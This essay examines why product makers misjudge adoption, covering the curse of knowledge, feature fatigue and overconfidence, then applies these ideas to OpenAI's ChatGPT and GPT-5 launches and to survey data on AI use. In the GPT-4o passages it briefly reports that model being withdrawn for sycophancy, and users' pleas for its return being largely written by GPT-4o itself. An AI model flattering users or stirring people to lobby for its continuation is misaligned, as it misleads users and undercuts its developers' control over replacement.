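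Fifty-seven of the 68 (84%) bought it. The buyers had bid an average of 401 points, but their scores improved by 129 points less than those of students who kept the original version. Those whose original controls worked well used the new ones only about 20% of the time in the first three games, when experimenting would have been most useful. Eight of them never tried the new controls. Meyer and Zhao (2007) point out in *The Psychology of Intuitive Forecasts of New Product Utility* that the buyers practiced too little to master the new controls, but enough to lower their scores.

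A second experiment with 90 students suggests that buyers had a reasonable idea of how much they would use the new controls but hardly took it into account when deciding how much to bid. Before bidding, the students predicted that they would use the new controls 40.4% of the time in the first three games, and the buyers actually used them 38.2% of the time. Thirty-eight students predicted that the new version would not raise their final score, yet they bid an average of 330 points for it.

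Trying the new version didn't help either. Students who played two free games with it bid 320 points on average, while comparable students who had none bid 308, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A buyer may reasonably pay for a feature to find out whether it's useful, and drop it if it isn't. But a buyer with that aim should then try the feature, and many of these students didn't.

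*Biases in Valuation Vs. Usage of Innovative Product Features* (Meyer, Zhao and Han, 2008), the published version of the work, explains the gap by hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give immediate costs and benefits far more weight than later ones. The effort of learning seems small at the time of purchase because it comes later, but when a game is about to start, that effort is immediate and the familiar controls are on the screen. Buyers are also generally optimistic about new capabilities.

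These results don't refute Gourville, whose argument concerns products that take something away. The new version of the game kept the old controls, so buyers gave up only points. The experiments do allow a rough check on the factor of three. Other students began with both sets of controls and could sell the one they used less. They asked for an average of 455 points, about 1.4 times what the students with free trials had bid for a second set. The ratio is only approximate, because the sellers had practiced much longer and were not selling exactly what the others were buying, but it is well below three.

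### Feature fatigue

Debora Thompson, Rebecca Hamilton and Roland Rust found a similar change in preferences with more ordinary products. According to CBS News' *Feature Fatigue Hits Gadget Users*, their three studies of digital video and audio players, reported in 2005, each had 130 to 190 undergraduates. Students rated players with different numbers of features, chose which features to add to their own, and compared players before and after using them.

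*Feature Fatigue Research Proves Simpler Products Are Better* (University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2006) reports that 66% of people in one study preferred the model with the most features before use, while 56% in another preferred a simpler one after use. Because the studies were separate, the percentages don't show how many individuals changed their minds. When players with 21 and 7 features were compared, people were more inclined to choose the one with 21, but those who had used it were less satisfied than those who had used the simpler one, and less likely to say they would choose it again.

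The students expected a player with more features to be harder to use, but still chose it because they cared more about what it could do. After using it, they cared more about how easy it was to use. AcaWiki's summary of the paper, *Feature Fatigue*, reports that the effect appeared in both experts and novices, so knowing more about such products did not protect people from it.

Hotel guests also misjudge what they will use. In *Which Features Increase Customer Retention?*, Hamilton, Rust and Dev (2017) surveyed guests of a global hotel company before and after their stay and found that they had overestimated their use of most of about 50 amenities. The amenities that attracted guests also differed from those that brought them back. In a separate survey of travelers, free internet access raised a hotel brand's predicted market share by 3% to 17%, compared with at most 3% for free bottled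 water. Yet of the three amenities the researchers examined closely, bottled water increased repeat visits the most.

A product team can therefore overestimate use even without the curse of knowledge. If the designer of the budgeting app asks customers whether they want a spending chart, they may say yes, buy the app partly for the chart, and never open the chart. The designer will then have overestimated use despite reporting customers' wishes accurately and predicting sales correctly.

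### Overconfidence in sales forecasts

Some forecasters err because they overestimate their own abilities. In *Behavioral Reasons for New Product Failure*, Markovitch, Steckel and colleagues (2014) studied 330 graduate business students in India. Each student ran a virtual paint company for five hours against five competitors and could read detailed reports on customers and rivals for free. The students designed new paints, set prices and decided how much to produce, launching 444 new products in all.

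Markovitch and colleagues called students overconfident if they predicted they would finish in the top fifth but finished in the bottom fifth. Sales of these students' new products fell short of their forecasts by 32% on average, compared with 22% for everyone else's. Overconfident students also charged 11.43% more, which was more than any difference in the quality of their paints could explain. Once the analysis controlled for price, overconfidence no longer had a significant effect of its own, so the researchers concluded that it worked entirely through pricing. Since overconfident students launched only 81 of the products, the study could easily have missed a smaller direct effect.

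Overconfident students had read as many research reports as the rest but probably made poorer use of them. Markovitch and colleagues compare them to Steve Jobs, who played down market research and priced the first iPhone so high that Apple cut the price by a third two months later. In the learning-time model, too high a price and too long a learning time both push away people who would otherwise have adopted.

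Students counted as overconfident only if they finished in the bottom fifth, and producing paint that nobody bought could put them there. Some may therefore have received the label because their forecasts were bad, rather than making bad forecasts because they were overconfident. The 22% shortfall among the other students is also hard to interpret. The measure counted unsold paint but not customers a company turned away for lack of stock, so even forecasters with no bias would have shown a shortfall on average.

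### How choosing the best idea inflates its forecast

Forecasts can be too high even if nobody is biased. *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, from the Tuck School of Business, describes a manager who estimates demand for five possible products at 35,000 to 58,000 units and launches the one with the highest estimate. A product is more likely to have the highest estimate if the manager has overestimated it, so the launched product will probably sell less than expected.

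Suppose five products each have a true demand of 46,000, and the estimates for them are 35,000, 41,000, 46,000, 50,000 and 58,000. The estimates are right on average, but the one for the product the manager chooses is 12,000 too high. The manager was right to choose the product with the highest estimate, and the only mistake was expecting demand to match that estimate.

Daniel Feiler, a researcher at Tuck, tested this with house prices. People looked at listings for recently sold homes, picked the one they thought had sold for the most, and estimated its price. They overestimated it by more than people who estimated the price of a home assigned to them at random.

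*From Noise to Bias* reports five experiments in which people's forecasts for new products were unbiased when they considered each product in isolation, but too high for the products they chose to launch. More complicated information made these forecasts even higher, even when it was statistically equivalent to a simpler version, because people interpreted it less consistently. Under some conditions, picking a product at random would have earned more than letting people choose.

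The same arithmetic applies to people. If employees' opinions of a proposed app are right on average, but only the most enthusiastic volunteer to work on it, the team will expect too much of the app from the start. This can happen even if the team members know no more than anyone else and haven't grown attached to the app. Gourville notes that companies call such people visionaries and believers. Working on the product may then make them more enthusiastic, which makes it hard to tell afterwards how enthusiastic they were when they joined.

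Self-interest also raises forecasts. Kahn writes in *Identifying the Biases in New Product Forecasting* that new product managers tend to inflate forecasts to get a product approved. If a company approves the proposals with the highest forecasts, it favors both honest overestimates and deliberate exaggeration, and a cautious manager with an equally good product may never launch it.

### Telling the explanations apart

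These explanations often predict the same disappointing launch, but they differ on who is likely to make the error and what would happen if the forecaster knew only what customers know.

| Explanation | Direction of the forecast error | Who makes it | If the forecaster had only users' knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curse of knowledge | Too high or too low | Anyone who knows more than users | It shrinks |
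| Projection | Too high or too low | People with unusual tastes | It remains |
| Attachment to one's own product | Too high | People who made it | It remains |
| Buyers' optimism about features | Too high for use, not for sales | Buyers, and anyone who relies on their answers | It remains |
| Overconfidence | Usually too high | People too sure of their own ability | It remains |
| Self-interest | Too high if approval or funding depends on it | People who gain from approval | It remains |
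| Choosing the best-looking product | Too high for launched products | Whoever chooses and forecasts | It remains |

The direction of the error is the easiest of these to check. When an insider forecasts too little use, the error is hard to explain by attachment, self-interest or the choice of whichever product looked best, and the curse of knowledge or projection fits better. But companies rarely launch products for which they forecast very little demand, so most forecasts that were too low are never tested. A list of launched products will therefore make insiders look more optimistic than they are.

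People who didn't develop a product can also overestimate its adoption. According to Gourville, industry analysts were far too optimistic about the Segway, whose supporters included Steve Jobs and Amazon's Jeff Bezos. The analysts had not built the scooter, so attachment to their own work can't explain their error. The curse of knowledge may explain it, since they knew more about technology than most of the public, but projection is just as plausible, since they probably also liked gadgets more.

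Knowledge is the most telling difference, but the evidence on it is mixed. The flickering-picture experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues showed that knowledge alone can distort judgments about other people. In the paint simulation, however, every student had access to the same reports, and the overconfident ones still did worse. In *From Noise to Bias*, a second independent forecast of the chosen product greatly reduced the overestimate, even when both forecasters had the same information. If the curse of knowledge had caused that overestimate, the second forecaster would have overestimated too.

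Second opinions do not remove every upward bias. GoodUI's *Experiment Estimation Study* collected 1,391 guesses about the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different visitors different versions of a web page and compares what they do. People overestimated the effect of a change by about 0.7 percentage points on average. Combining their guesses made the estimates more precise, but the estimates were still too high. This suggests that forecasters share an optimistic bias, but it does not show what causes it.

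A company could separate most of these causes by running an experiment before a launch. It would choose employees at random from outside the project, train half of them thoroughly on the product, and show the other half only what customers will see. Both groups and the product team would forecast what share of buyers will still use the product after six months, and the company would later compare the forecasts with the actual share. If the trained outsiders made larger errors than the untrained ones, that would be direct evidence for the curse of knowledge.

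If the product team's forecast was higher still, the extra error would have to come from something other than training, such as attachment, self-interest or the enthusiasm that led people to join. The company could test for self-interest by asking half the team to forecast in private, with a bonus for accuracy and no effect on the launch decision. To separate attachment from earlier enthusiasm, it would also need forecasts the team members made before they started work on the product.

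## Two OpenAI launches that surprised their makers

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, without expecting much demand, but the public took it up faster than almost any consumer product before it. In August 2025 the company made the opposite mistake when it moved ChatGPT's users to a new set of models called GPT-5. It expected nearly everyone to be pleased, but many users were furious.

### What OpenAI expected from ChatGPT

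Some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to an Atlantic article quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced a million users within five days, at least ten times the highest guess.

The story comes from one employee, and the passage doesn't include the other guesses or the number of people who made them. Many of the staff didn't know about the launch. The bet was also about how many people would try ChatGPT, not how many would adopt it, though its later growth shows that many kept using it.

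Senior staff had doubts too. Brockman told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it," as Willison (2025) recalls. OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that fall to build specialized ones, and returned to it after its own employees showed little interest in those. Jeremy Kahn (2023) reports in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, a Fortune article, that people who tested the chatbot before its release were unsure what to talk to it about. Brockman described the public release as almost a last resort. In January 2023, chief executive Sam Altman told investors and journalists that he would have expected about a tenth of the excitement.

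Other staff explained their surprise in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, an MIT Technology Review interview (Heaven, 2023). John Schulman, a cofounder, had expected ChatGPT to gain a following but not to become mainstream. Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on it, thought the odds were poor because so many people had already tried to build a general-purpose chatbot. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, gave the explanation closest to the curse of knowledge. She said staff work on the models so much that "we forget how surprising they can be for the outside world."

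### An old model in a new window

The technology in ChatGPT was familiar to the people who built it. They started from GPT-3.5, a family of language models that OpenAI had released months earlier, and trained it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's responses and mark the ones they prefer, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. OpenAI had already used this method for InstructGPT, a model released in January 2022. For ChatGPT, the team added some conversations to the training data and adjusted the process a little.

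Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, told Heaven that the same basic models had been available for almost a year through an application programming interface (API), which lets software developers connect a model to their own programs. Schulman said ChatGPT did not differ substantially from its predecessors on standard benchmarks, the tests researchers use to compare models.

Nearly everything about ChatGPT was new to the public. OpenAI had not pitched its earlier models to ordinary users. Now anyone could sign up for free, type a question in plain English and read the answer a moment later. If the answer missed the point, they could say so and get another.

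The staff's knowledge could have made the model seem ordinary to them and so lowered their forecast, as Agarwal describes. The budgeting app's engineer had become jaded in the same way.

They may also have underestimated how hard the older models were for outsiders to use, and so how much a chat window would help. Suppose, as in the earlier model of learning time, that people's patience varies evenly from 0 to 60 minutes. Newcomers need 55 minutes to learn the old version and 5 to learn the new one, while an expert needs 5 minutes for either. Then 8% of newcomers adopted the old version and 92% will adopt the new one. An expert with a bias index of 0.5 believes the old version took newcomers only 30 minutes to learn, so half of them should have adopted it. Since only 8% did, the expert concludes that most people weren't interested. The expert expects easier use to add 42 percentage points,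 the rise from 50% to 92%, and adding that to the actual 8% gives a forecast of 50%.

An expert who overestimates what users can do will usually forecast too much adoption. In this example the expert forecasts too little, because they start from the poor record of a product that was harder to use and blame it on lack of interest. Schulman's remark about benchmarks fits this explanation, but it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI reasoned this way.

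### Other reasons to expect little

The staff knew ChatGPT's faults well. "It couldn't even do arithmetic," Fedus recalls in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), and it sometimes made things up. This knowledge could have produced the curse if staff assumed the public would see the faults as clearly as they did. Altman said at the January event that such systems look incredible in a first demonstration and that their weaknesses show after a hundred uses. Few people would have used ChatGPT a hundred times in the week the bet covered.

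But wrong sums are easy to spot, and many users probably noticed them and carried on. If staff expected those users to leave, they misjudged the users' tastes and overestimated how much accuracy mattered to them.

Staff also had reasons for caution that required no inside knowledge. Shortly before the launch, Meta had withdrawn its AI bot, Galactica, because it produced inaccurate information. Fedus mentioned this a year later when explaining the low expectations, according to Teo's Business Insider article *ChatGPT just turned one*. An outsider who knew about Galactica and the earlier chatbots might have had equally low expectations.

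OpenAI meant the launch to be small as well. It called ChatGPT a "low-key research preview" and announced it with a blog post and a tweet. It wanted feedback to help fix the model's flaws. Brockman wrote that the team expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4, a more capable model that OpenAI released the following March. A guess of 100,000 users in a week was not obviously foolish for a product with almost no publicity. The people who bet may have judged ChatGPT's usefulness fairly well but failed to foresee how fast screenshots of it would spread on Twitter.

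Accounts differ on how testers reacted before the release. Brockman remembered testers who didn't know what to do with the chatbot, whereas Schulman said that testers of earlier versions had positive impressions. Both may be right if people enjoyed talking to it but found no regular use for it. If testers who lacked the staff's knowledge were lukewarm too, that knowledge is unlikely to be the main cause of the low forecast. But Leike described the people with early access as "trusted users," so they may have been much more familiar with AI than the public was.

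Brockman's remark that nobody at OpenAI was enamored of ChatGPT suggests projection instead. An employee who could already query the models directly gained little from a chat window, and may have assumed that other people would gain little too. But that employee's opinion reflects both what they know and what they like, so we can't tell from the remark which explanation is right.

Most of this evidence comes from people looking back after ChatGPT had succeeded. Hindsight bias usually makes people remember their forecasts as closer to the outcome than they were, so it is unlikely to have created the staff's memories of surprise, though it may have led Schulman and Fedus to remember more confidence than they had. The staff's explanations are less reliable than their memories of surprise. Agarwal's point about familiarity could also have explained a flop, since people who use a model all day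 may forget that newcomers don't know what to ask it, which was the problem Brockman's testers had.

Altman's launch-day posts are more reliable on this point because he wrote them before the outcome was known. He described ChatGPT as an early demo with many limitations, but also predicted that language interfaces would be "a big deal." He apparently expected the idea to matter eventually and didn't expect this version to be the one that caught on.

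### A menu that few people used

By the summer of 2025, paying ChatGPT subscribers picked a model from a menu. The default was GPT-4o, which answered quickly. The other choices included GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o3, o4-mini and o4-mini-high. The last three were reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering and so are slower but stronger on hard problems.

The names gave a newcomer almost no help. They didn't indicate that o3 was a reasoning model and GPT-4.5 was not, or that OpenAI considered o3 more intelligent than o4-mini, despite the lower number. A newcomer could also easily confuse 4o with o4. OpenAI's employees knew all this, and so did the enthusiasts who asked for more choice and were best able to use it. In its running log of changes, *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI says it added GPT-4.1 to the menu in May 2025 "by popular demand," after the model had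 become a favorite among developers.

Three days after GPT-5 replaced this menu, Altman published figures for the share of people who used a reasoning model on a given day, and Willison reposted them.

| | Before GPT-5 | Soon after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Free users | under 1% | 7% |
| Subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan | 7% | 24% |

The figure for Plus subscribers is more informative because they had a full menu of models and free users did not. But it is a daily share, so some of the other 93% may have used a reasoning model on other days. A daily share of 7% would mean a weekly share of 7% if the same people used one every day, and nearly half if each user did so only once a week.

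Low use fits the curse of knowledge, since the menu's designers knew what the names meant but most users did not. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who had early access to GPT-5. He had found that a surprising number of people had never seen what AI could do, because they were "stuck on GPT-4o" and didn't know which other models were better.

Some subscribers probably did know and had no reason to switch, since a person who wants a recipe or a birthday message gains little by waiting a minute for it. Altman's figures also can't show that OpenAI misjudged its users, because they don't include a forecast of how many people would use the menu. By August 2025 the company had evidently concluded that the menu wasn't working, since it designed GPT-5 to work without it.

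### Letting software choose

GPT-5 is a group of models. In ChatGPT, software called a router sent each message to a quick model or a reasoning one, depending on how hard the question seemed. Free users relied entirely on the router, while paying users could also select the reasoning version, GPT-5 Thinking. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that combining several models in this way went back to about 2018.

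A router removes the need to know the models' names only if it chooses well. According to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, GPT-5's router broke for part of the first day, and Altman admitted that this had made the model seem "way dumber". Mollick found the router's choices somewhat arbitrary even when it worked, and it treated one problem as easy about two-thirds of the time. Mowshowitz advised people to select the model by hand, but as Mollick pointed out, that helped only those who paid and knew to use GPT-5 Thinking. People who didn't know which model to pick were again at a disadvantage, as they had been with the old menu, though there were fewer names to learn.

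The rise in the use of reasoning models is therefore hard to interpret. Some people chose GPT-5 Thinking, perhaps to try a new release, while the router sent other people's questions to a reasoning model without asking them. Those people had not learned which model was better, and some may not have wanted to wait longer for an answer.

OpenAI changed the system repeatedly over the following year:

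| Date | Change | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| August 12, 2025 | Users can choose Auto (the router), Fast or Thinking | Some people will find the extra control useful |
| September 17, 2025 | Paying users can set how long GPT-5 Thinking takes | Some people found its answers too slow |
| December 11, 2025 | No router for users of the free plan or Go, a cheap subscription; they get a quick model unless they select Thinking | "To maximize choice" |
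| June 10, 2026 | Plus and Pro subscribers choose between levels such as Instant, Medium and High, with automatic switching optional | Easier to balance speed and effort |
| August 6, 2026 | OpenAI announces a Think button for free and Go users | Help with harder questions |

The reason for the December change is disputed. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes it to saving money. OpenAI's explanation is weak, because free users could have had both the router and a way to override it, as paying users did. Reasoning takes more computing time, so the company had a financial motive to make it less automatic.

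Cost and users' impatience could both have played a part. OpenAI reported in early 2026 that it had shortened the standard thinking time because it "observed users prefer faster responses." The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that people have learned to expect faster products to be better, and that OpenAI should teach them otherwise. On that view, some people would wait if they knew how much better the slower answer was, though others would still prefer the quick one. OpenAI could estimate the size of each group by showing a sample of users both answers to their own question, with the time each took, and asking which they would have wanted.

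The newest menu at least describes the choice in terms a newcomer can understand. "High" means more effort than "Medium," whereas "o3" means nothing to someone who hasn't followed OpenAI's releases. In October 2026 the company also made waiting less of a problem. According to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), GPT-6 can begin answering while still thinking and then add to the answer.

### The removal of GPT-4o

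Users lost access to the older models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5. Willison noted at the time that OpenAI gave no notice period and that old GPT-4o conversations opened in GPT-5.

Complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* distinguishes people who had lost a way of working from those who felt they had lost a companion. One user wrote, in a post that drew 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o "wasn't just a tool for me" and had helped with anxiety and depression. Within days, Altman promised to bring the model back for paying users, and it was back on their menu by August 12.

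Altman admitted that OpenAI "for sure underestimated" how much people cared about some of the things they liked in GPT-4o, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways. At a dinner with reporters that week, described in Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, executives said they had assumed just about everyone would be happy with a better model. When asked, Altman said he had felt "not an ounce" of grief over GPT-4o himself.

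That answer makes projection a plausible explanation, but most users may have been as indifferent as Altman. He said only a very small percentage of them had such relationships with a model. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users at the time would have been 700,000 people, more than enough to fill a forum. OpenAI may have judged most of its users correctly but mistakenly ignored the rest.

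Some of the anger also had causes unrelated to GPT-4o's personality. The broken router gave people worse answers, and temporary limits restricted their use of the better models. Gourville's argument about loss aversion applies too, since OpenAI took away something people already had. Users might have complained less if the company had kept GPT-4o available and let them switch to GPT-5 when they were ready.

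A smaller dispute over ChatGPT's voice feature suggests that the lack of notice was only part of the problem. On the day it launched GPT-5, OpenAI announced that it would retire its older Standard Voice in 30 days and move everyone to a newer version. People objected despite the notice. In September OpenAI kept the old voice available after hearing that it was "special to some folks."

### What users didn't know and what they didn't want

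OpenAI seems to have misjudged what users knew when it designed the menu, and what they liked when it removed GPT-4o. Someone who stayed with GPT-4o because they had never heard of o3 might have switched if a friend had explained the names. But learning that GPT-5 scored higher on benchmarks would not have changed the mind of a user who had tried it and still missed GPT-4o's warmth.

In August 2025 the two problems were hard to separate. Before GPT-5 launched, the usage figures for GPT-4o included both people who preferred it and people who didn't know there was anything else, so OpenAI could learn little from them about how many would miss it. After the launch, some of the people who complained about GPT-5 had used only its quick version, and they might have liked GPT-5 Thinking or found it just as cold.

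OpenAI's staff also knew too little about some of their users. The curse of knowledge doesn't explain this, because the staff would not have learned that these users existed by setting aside everything they knew about benchmarks. A pseudonymous employee who posts as "roon" wrote that strange things were going on with GPT-4o "on a scale I didn't appreciate" until the company tried to remove it. Roon added in the same post that many of the messages asking for the model's return were clearly written by GPT-4o.

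OpenAI had another reason to favor a cooler model. In April 2025 it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too agreeable, a fault researchers call sycophancy, so it knew before the GPT-5 launch that a model's manner could be a serious matter. Altman said that GPT-5 should become warmer, but also that the company wanted to encourage healthy use. OpenAI may have deliberately removed some of what users missed, in which case its mistake was to underestimate how strongly they would object.

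OpenAI later changed GPT-5 to suit users' tastes. It made the model warmer on August 15, after users called it too reserved, and in December it added settings for warmth, enthusiasm and emojis. Altman had used emojis as an example in August, saying that some people love them and others never want to see one. No single personality could have pleased both groups, however well the staff understood the average user.

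GPT-4o remained available to paying users for another six months. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, and Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 had by then become the most popular choice. But free users had never regained GPT-4o, and paying users had to choose it over the default, so GPT-5.2's popularity doesn't show which model people would have picked if both had been equally easy to choose. Altman had promised "plenty of notice," but OpenAI retired GPT-4o on February 13, 15 days after the announcement.

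### Judging a product by what the model can do

OpenAI's staff may have misjudged both launches because they focused on capability. They expected little from ChatGPT because it scored about the same on benchmarks as models that had been available for months. GPT-5 scored higher than its predecessors, so they expected people to welcome it. In both cases, users responded strongly to things that benchmarks hardly measure, such as a free chat window or a friendly manner. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in March 2026, when it wrote that tone and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks."

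The advantage of this explanation is that it predicts the direction of each error from the benchmark scores, which were known beforehand. It doesn't show whether the cause was the curse of knowledge or projection. Staff knew the scores and most of the public didn't, but staff also cared about them more. Projection fits GPT-4o better, because many of the people who complained had used both models and could compare them. For ChatGPT, either would have led to the same low forecast.

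These two launches are famous partly because their outcomes were unexpected, so they don't show how often OpenAI misjudges its users. The company has launched many other features and soon dropped some of them. Pulse, which sent users a daily set of personalized updates, lasted less than nine months before OpenAI moved its functions into scheduled tasks. Group chats, which let several people share a conversation with ChatGPT, closed to new users within eight months of their first trial. Only OpenAI's internal forecasts for all of these products, including the ones that turned out as expected, would show whether the company tends to expect too much or too little.

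## Heavy users of AI, the wider public and forecasts of adoption

OpenAI's staff, who worked with AI all day, misjudged people who did not. In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Tesla, wrote on X that a similar divide had opened between heavy and casual users of AI, who had come to hold very different views of what it can do.

According to Karpathy, many casual users had tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and still judged AI by the mistakes it made then. Heavy users paid up to $200 a month for the newest models and used them for programming, mathematics or research. His main example, which Willison quotes, compares two OpenAI products. ChatGPT's voice mode got very simple questions wrong, while Codex, a paid coding agent, could work for an hour on its own and reorganize a whole program. (An agent is an AI system that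 carries out a series of steps without waiting for instructions.) Willison added that voice mode ran on a model from the GPT-4o era, whose knowledge stopped in April 2024. Few people would guess this, because they assume the AI they can talk to is the smartest one.

Karpathy gave two reasons why AI had improved fastest at technical work. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, so developers can train a model by rewarding the attempts that pass. Scoring a letter automatically is much harder. Technical work is also worth more to business customers, so AI companies assign more people to it. Karpathy thought AI's help with ordinary writing, advice and searches had improved much less noticeably.

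Experts' own views can go out of date just as quickly. In October 2025 Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that agents able to do an employee's job "just don't work" and were about a decade away. He had also found the coding agents of the time unhelpful on a personal project. By February 2026 he was writing that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since." A programmer who tried one in October and gave up would have largely agreed with Karpathy at the time, but that judgment would have been out of date by the new year.

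### Different products and different needs

The curse of knowledge would lead heavy users to assume that everyone else knows what the best models can do. Karpathy made the opposite point, that most people have not seen those models. A casual user who calls voice mode unreliable is judging it correctly, but disagrees with a programmer about "AI" partly because they are judging different products.

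Heavy users and the wider public also need different things. Suppose 100 office workers use only a free chatbot. Twenty of them have regular work that an agent could do but have never heard of agents, and the other 80 have no such work. A programmer who expects all 100 to start using agents will be wrong about every one. Telling everyone about agents would persuade at most 20 to use them, so the curse of knowledge can explain at most 20 of the programmer's 100 mistakes. Ignorance and lack of need probably also kept most ChatGPT subscribers from using reasoning models in 2025.

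Heavy users may also be a poor guide to what others could achieve with the same tools. Axios' *The three realities of AI* cites a report by the AI company Anthropic, which found that experienced users attempted harder tasks and succeeded more often. They may have improved with practice, but people whose first attempts failed may also have given up, which would leave mostly successful users in the experienced group. Few people could copy Karpathy's routine, which by then meant giving instructions to groups of agents for 16 hours a day.

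Axios divides people into power users, doubters and "resisters", who understand AI, think they know where it is going and reject it. As examples of resistance, it cites protests in San Francisco and in towns where companies plan data centers, and a Meta engineer who wrote in a viral post, "I'm done with tech". Axios doesn't estimate how many resisters there are, and protests are weak evidence of their number.

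An expert who mistakes resisters for doubters will expect them to change their minds once they see a better model. This is closer to projection than to the curse of knowledge, because resisters already know roughly what the expert knows. But people can dislike AI and still use it. A programmer who fears losing their job to AI may use it every day because their employer insists, or because colleagues who use it work faster.

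### Who uses AI, how often and for what

The most regular US figures come from the Real-Time Population Survey, which polls about 5,000 people aged 18 to 64 online each round. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reported that 54.6% of this age group used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code), up 10 percentage points in a year. By August 2026 the share was 60.8%, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes the survey's results.

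Use at work has risen less steadily. The table combines the August figures with figures from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, Nordqvist's *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (2026), and TechInformed, which cites economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

| Date | Workers using AI for work | Work hours using AI | Work hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
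| Late 2024 | | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| November 2025 | 40.7% | | |
| January–February 2026 | 43% | 5.2% | |
| May 2026 | 45.2% | 6.3% | 2.2% |
| August 2026 | 40.5% | 5.3% | 2.1% |

Each round includes about 3,500 workers, so chance alone would seldom produce a drop as large as the one between May and August. Still, one low reading is not enough to establish a decline, and summer vacations may explain some of the drop, since teachers and others use less AI for work while they are off.

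In the August figures, 40.5% of workers used AI, but it accounted for only 5.3% of all work hours. If users work as many hours as other workers, the average user spends about 13% of the working week with AI, or five hours out of 40.

Other surveys give quite different totals. Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees in February 2026. Half used AI in their jobs, but only 28% did so daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. The Federal Reserve's *Employment and Job Quality* found that one in four workers had used generative AI for their job in the month before its 2025 survey. Much of the gap comes from the period each survey covered, since Gallup's half includes people who used AI at any time in a year. The Federal Reserve also ran its survey earlier, when fewer people used AI.

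The number of people who use AI frequently is a better guide to adoption than the number who have ever tried it. The *2025 Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy* (Wagener, 2025) reported that 17% of US adults used AI daily, up from 12% eight months earlier, while about three in five had tried it. It was published by a technology industry association whose members benefit from the impression of rapid growth, but the survey's figure for people who have tried AI is close to the Real-Time Population Survey's.

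People use AI for a wide range of work. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* describes a survey about ten common tasks. Among workers who did each task, the share using AI ranged from 25% for maintaining records to 57% for designing systems and software. One in five workers had given AI at least one task they used to hand to a coworker or contractor.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on tasks. In four survey rounds from August 2025 to May 2026, the researchers asked workers for their occupation and showed them that occupation's ten most important tasks, as listed in a government database. Workers marked the tasks they did and then the ones they used AI for. Use was highest in management, business, finance and computing, and for tasks such as analyzing data and writing. It was lowest in personal services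 and for tasks that involved working with people, equipment or their hands.

Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI, but the share passed 70% in only one occupation in six and in no task. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary of the research, adds that only 40% of occupations had at least half of their workers using AI. Even among people doing nearly the same work, only some use AI, so an expert who knows that AI can do a task still doesn't know which of the people doing it will use AI.

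An AI company could easily miss this, because its chat records leave out people who don't use its products. The records can also give a misleading picture of users' work. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with published studies of chats. Software had classed more than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations as editing written materials, though only 2.4% of workers have an occupation that lists this as a task. Most people edit as part of something else, such as preparing a report or a legal document, and software can't identify that work from the chat alone.

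### AI experts and the US public

In 2025 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, reported on surveys of more than 5,000 US adults and about 1,000 AI experts. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed the results with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. These were the largest differences they discussed:

| | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Very concerned that AI will cause job losses | 25% | 56% |
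| Willing to trust AI with important decisions | 51% | 13% |
| Think people (experts) or they themselves (public) interact with AI several times a day or more | nearly 80% | 27% |

The last row comes closest to a test of the curse of knowledge, because it records experts' opinions about other people. The figure of nearly 80% is the share of experts who held an opinion, not their estimate of how many people use AI, so it doesn't show that they overestimated use threefold. The experts may also have been right. Someone who checks a spam folder, follows a map and scrolls through recommended videos has encountered AI several times in a morning without necessarily noticing it. Yam made this point about the public's awareness, and it suggests that the public was mistaken rather than the experts.

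The question is also about encountering AI, which is very different from choosing to use it. Wiblin remembered the result as an estimate of how many people regularly used ChatGPT or a similar tool, until Yam gave the actual wording. At the time, 34% of US adults had used ChatGPT at least once, twice the share in 2023.

The other two rows concern attitudes. Experts may worry less about jobs because they know more about AI, or because they expect to keep their own. Most of the public don't seem to think AI is trivial. Only 21% said that people make too much of it, while 36% said too little and another 36% thought the descriptions were about right. About three-quarters were willing to let AI help with everyday tasks. A company that forecast low use because the public is worried would therefore probably underestimate use.

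One exchange in the interview shows how readily people judge public opinion by their own views. When Pew asked about AI in mental health support, 36% of adults wanted it to have no role and 45% accepted at least some role. Wiblin thought the 36% were making a big mistake. Yam recalled that someone in public health had just reacted with disbelief that as many as 45% would accept it.

### Forecasts that can be scored

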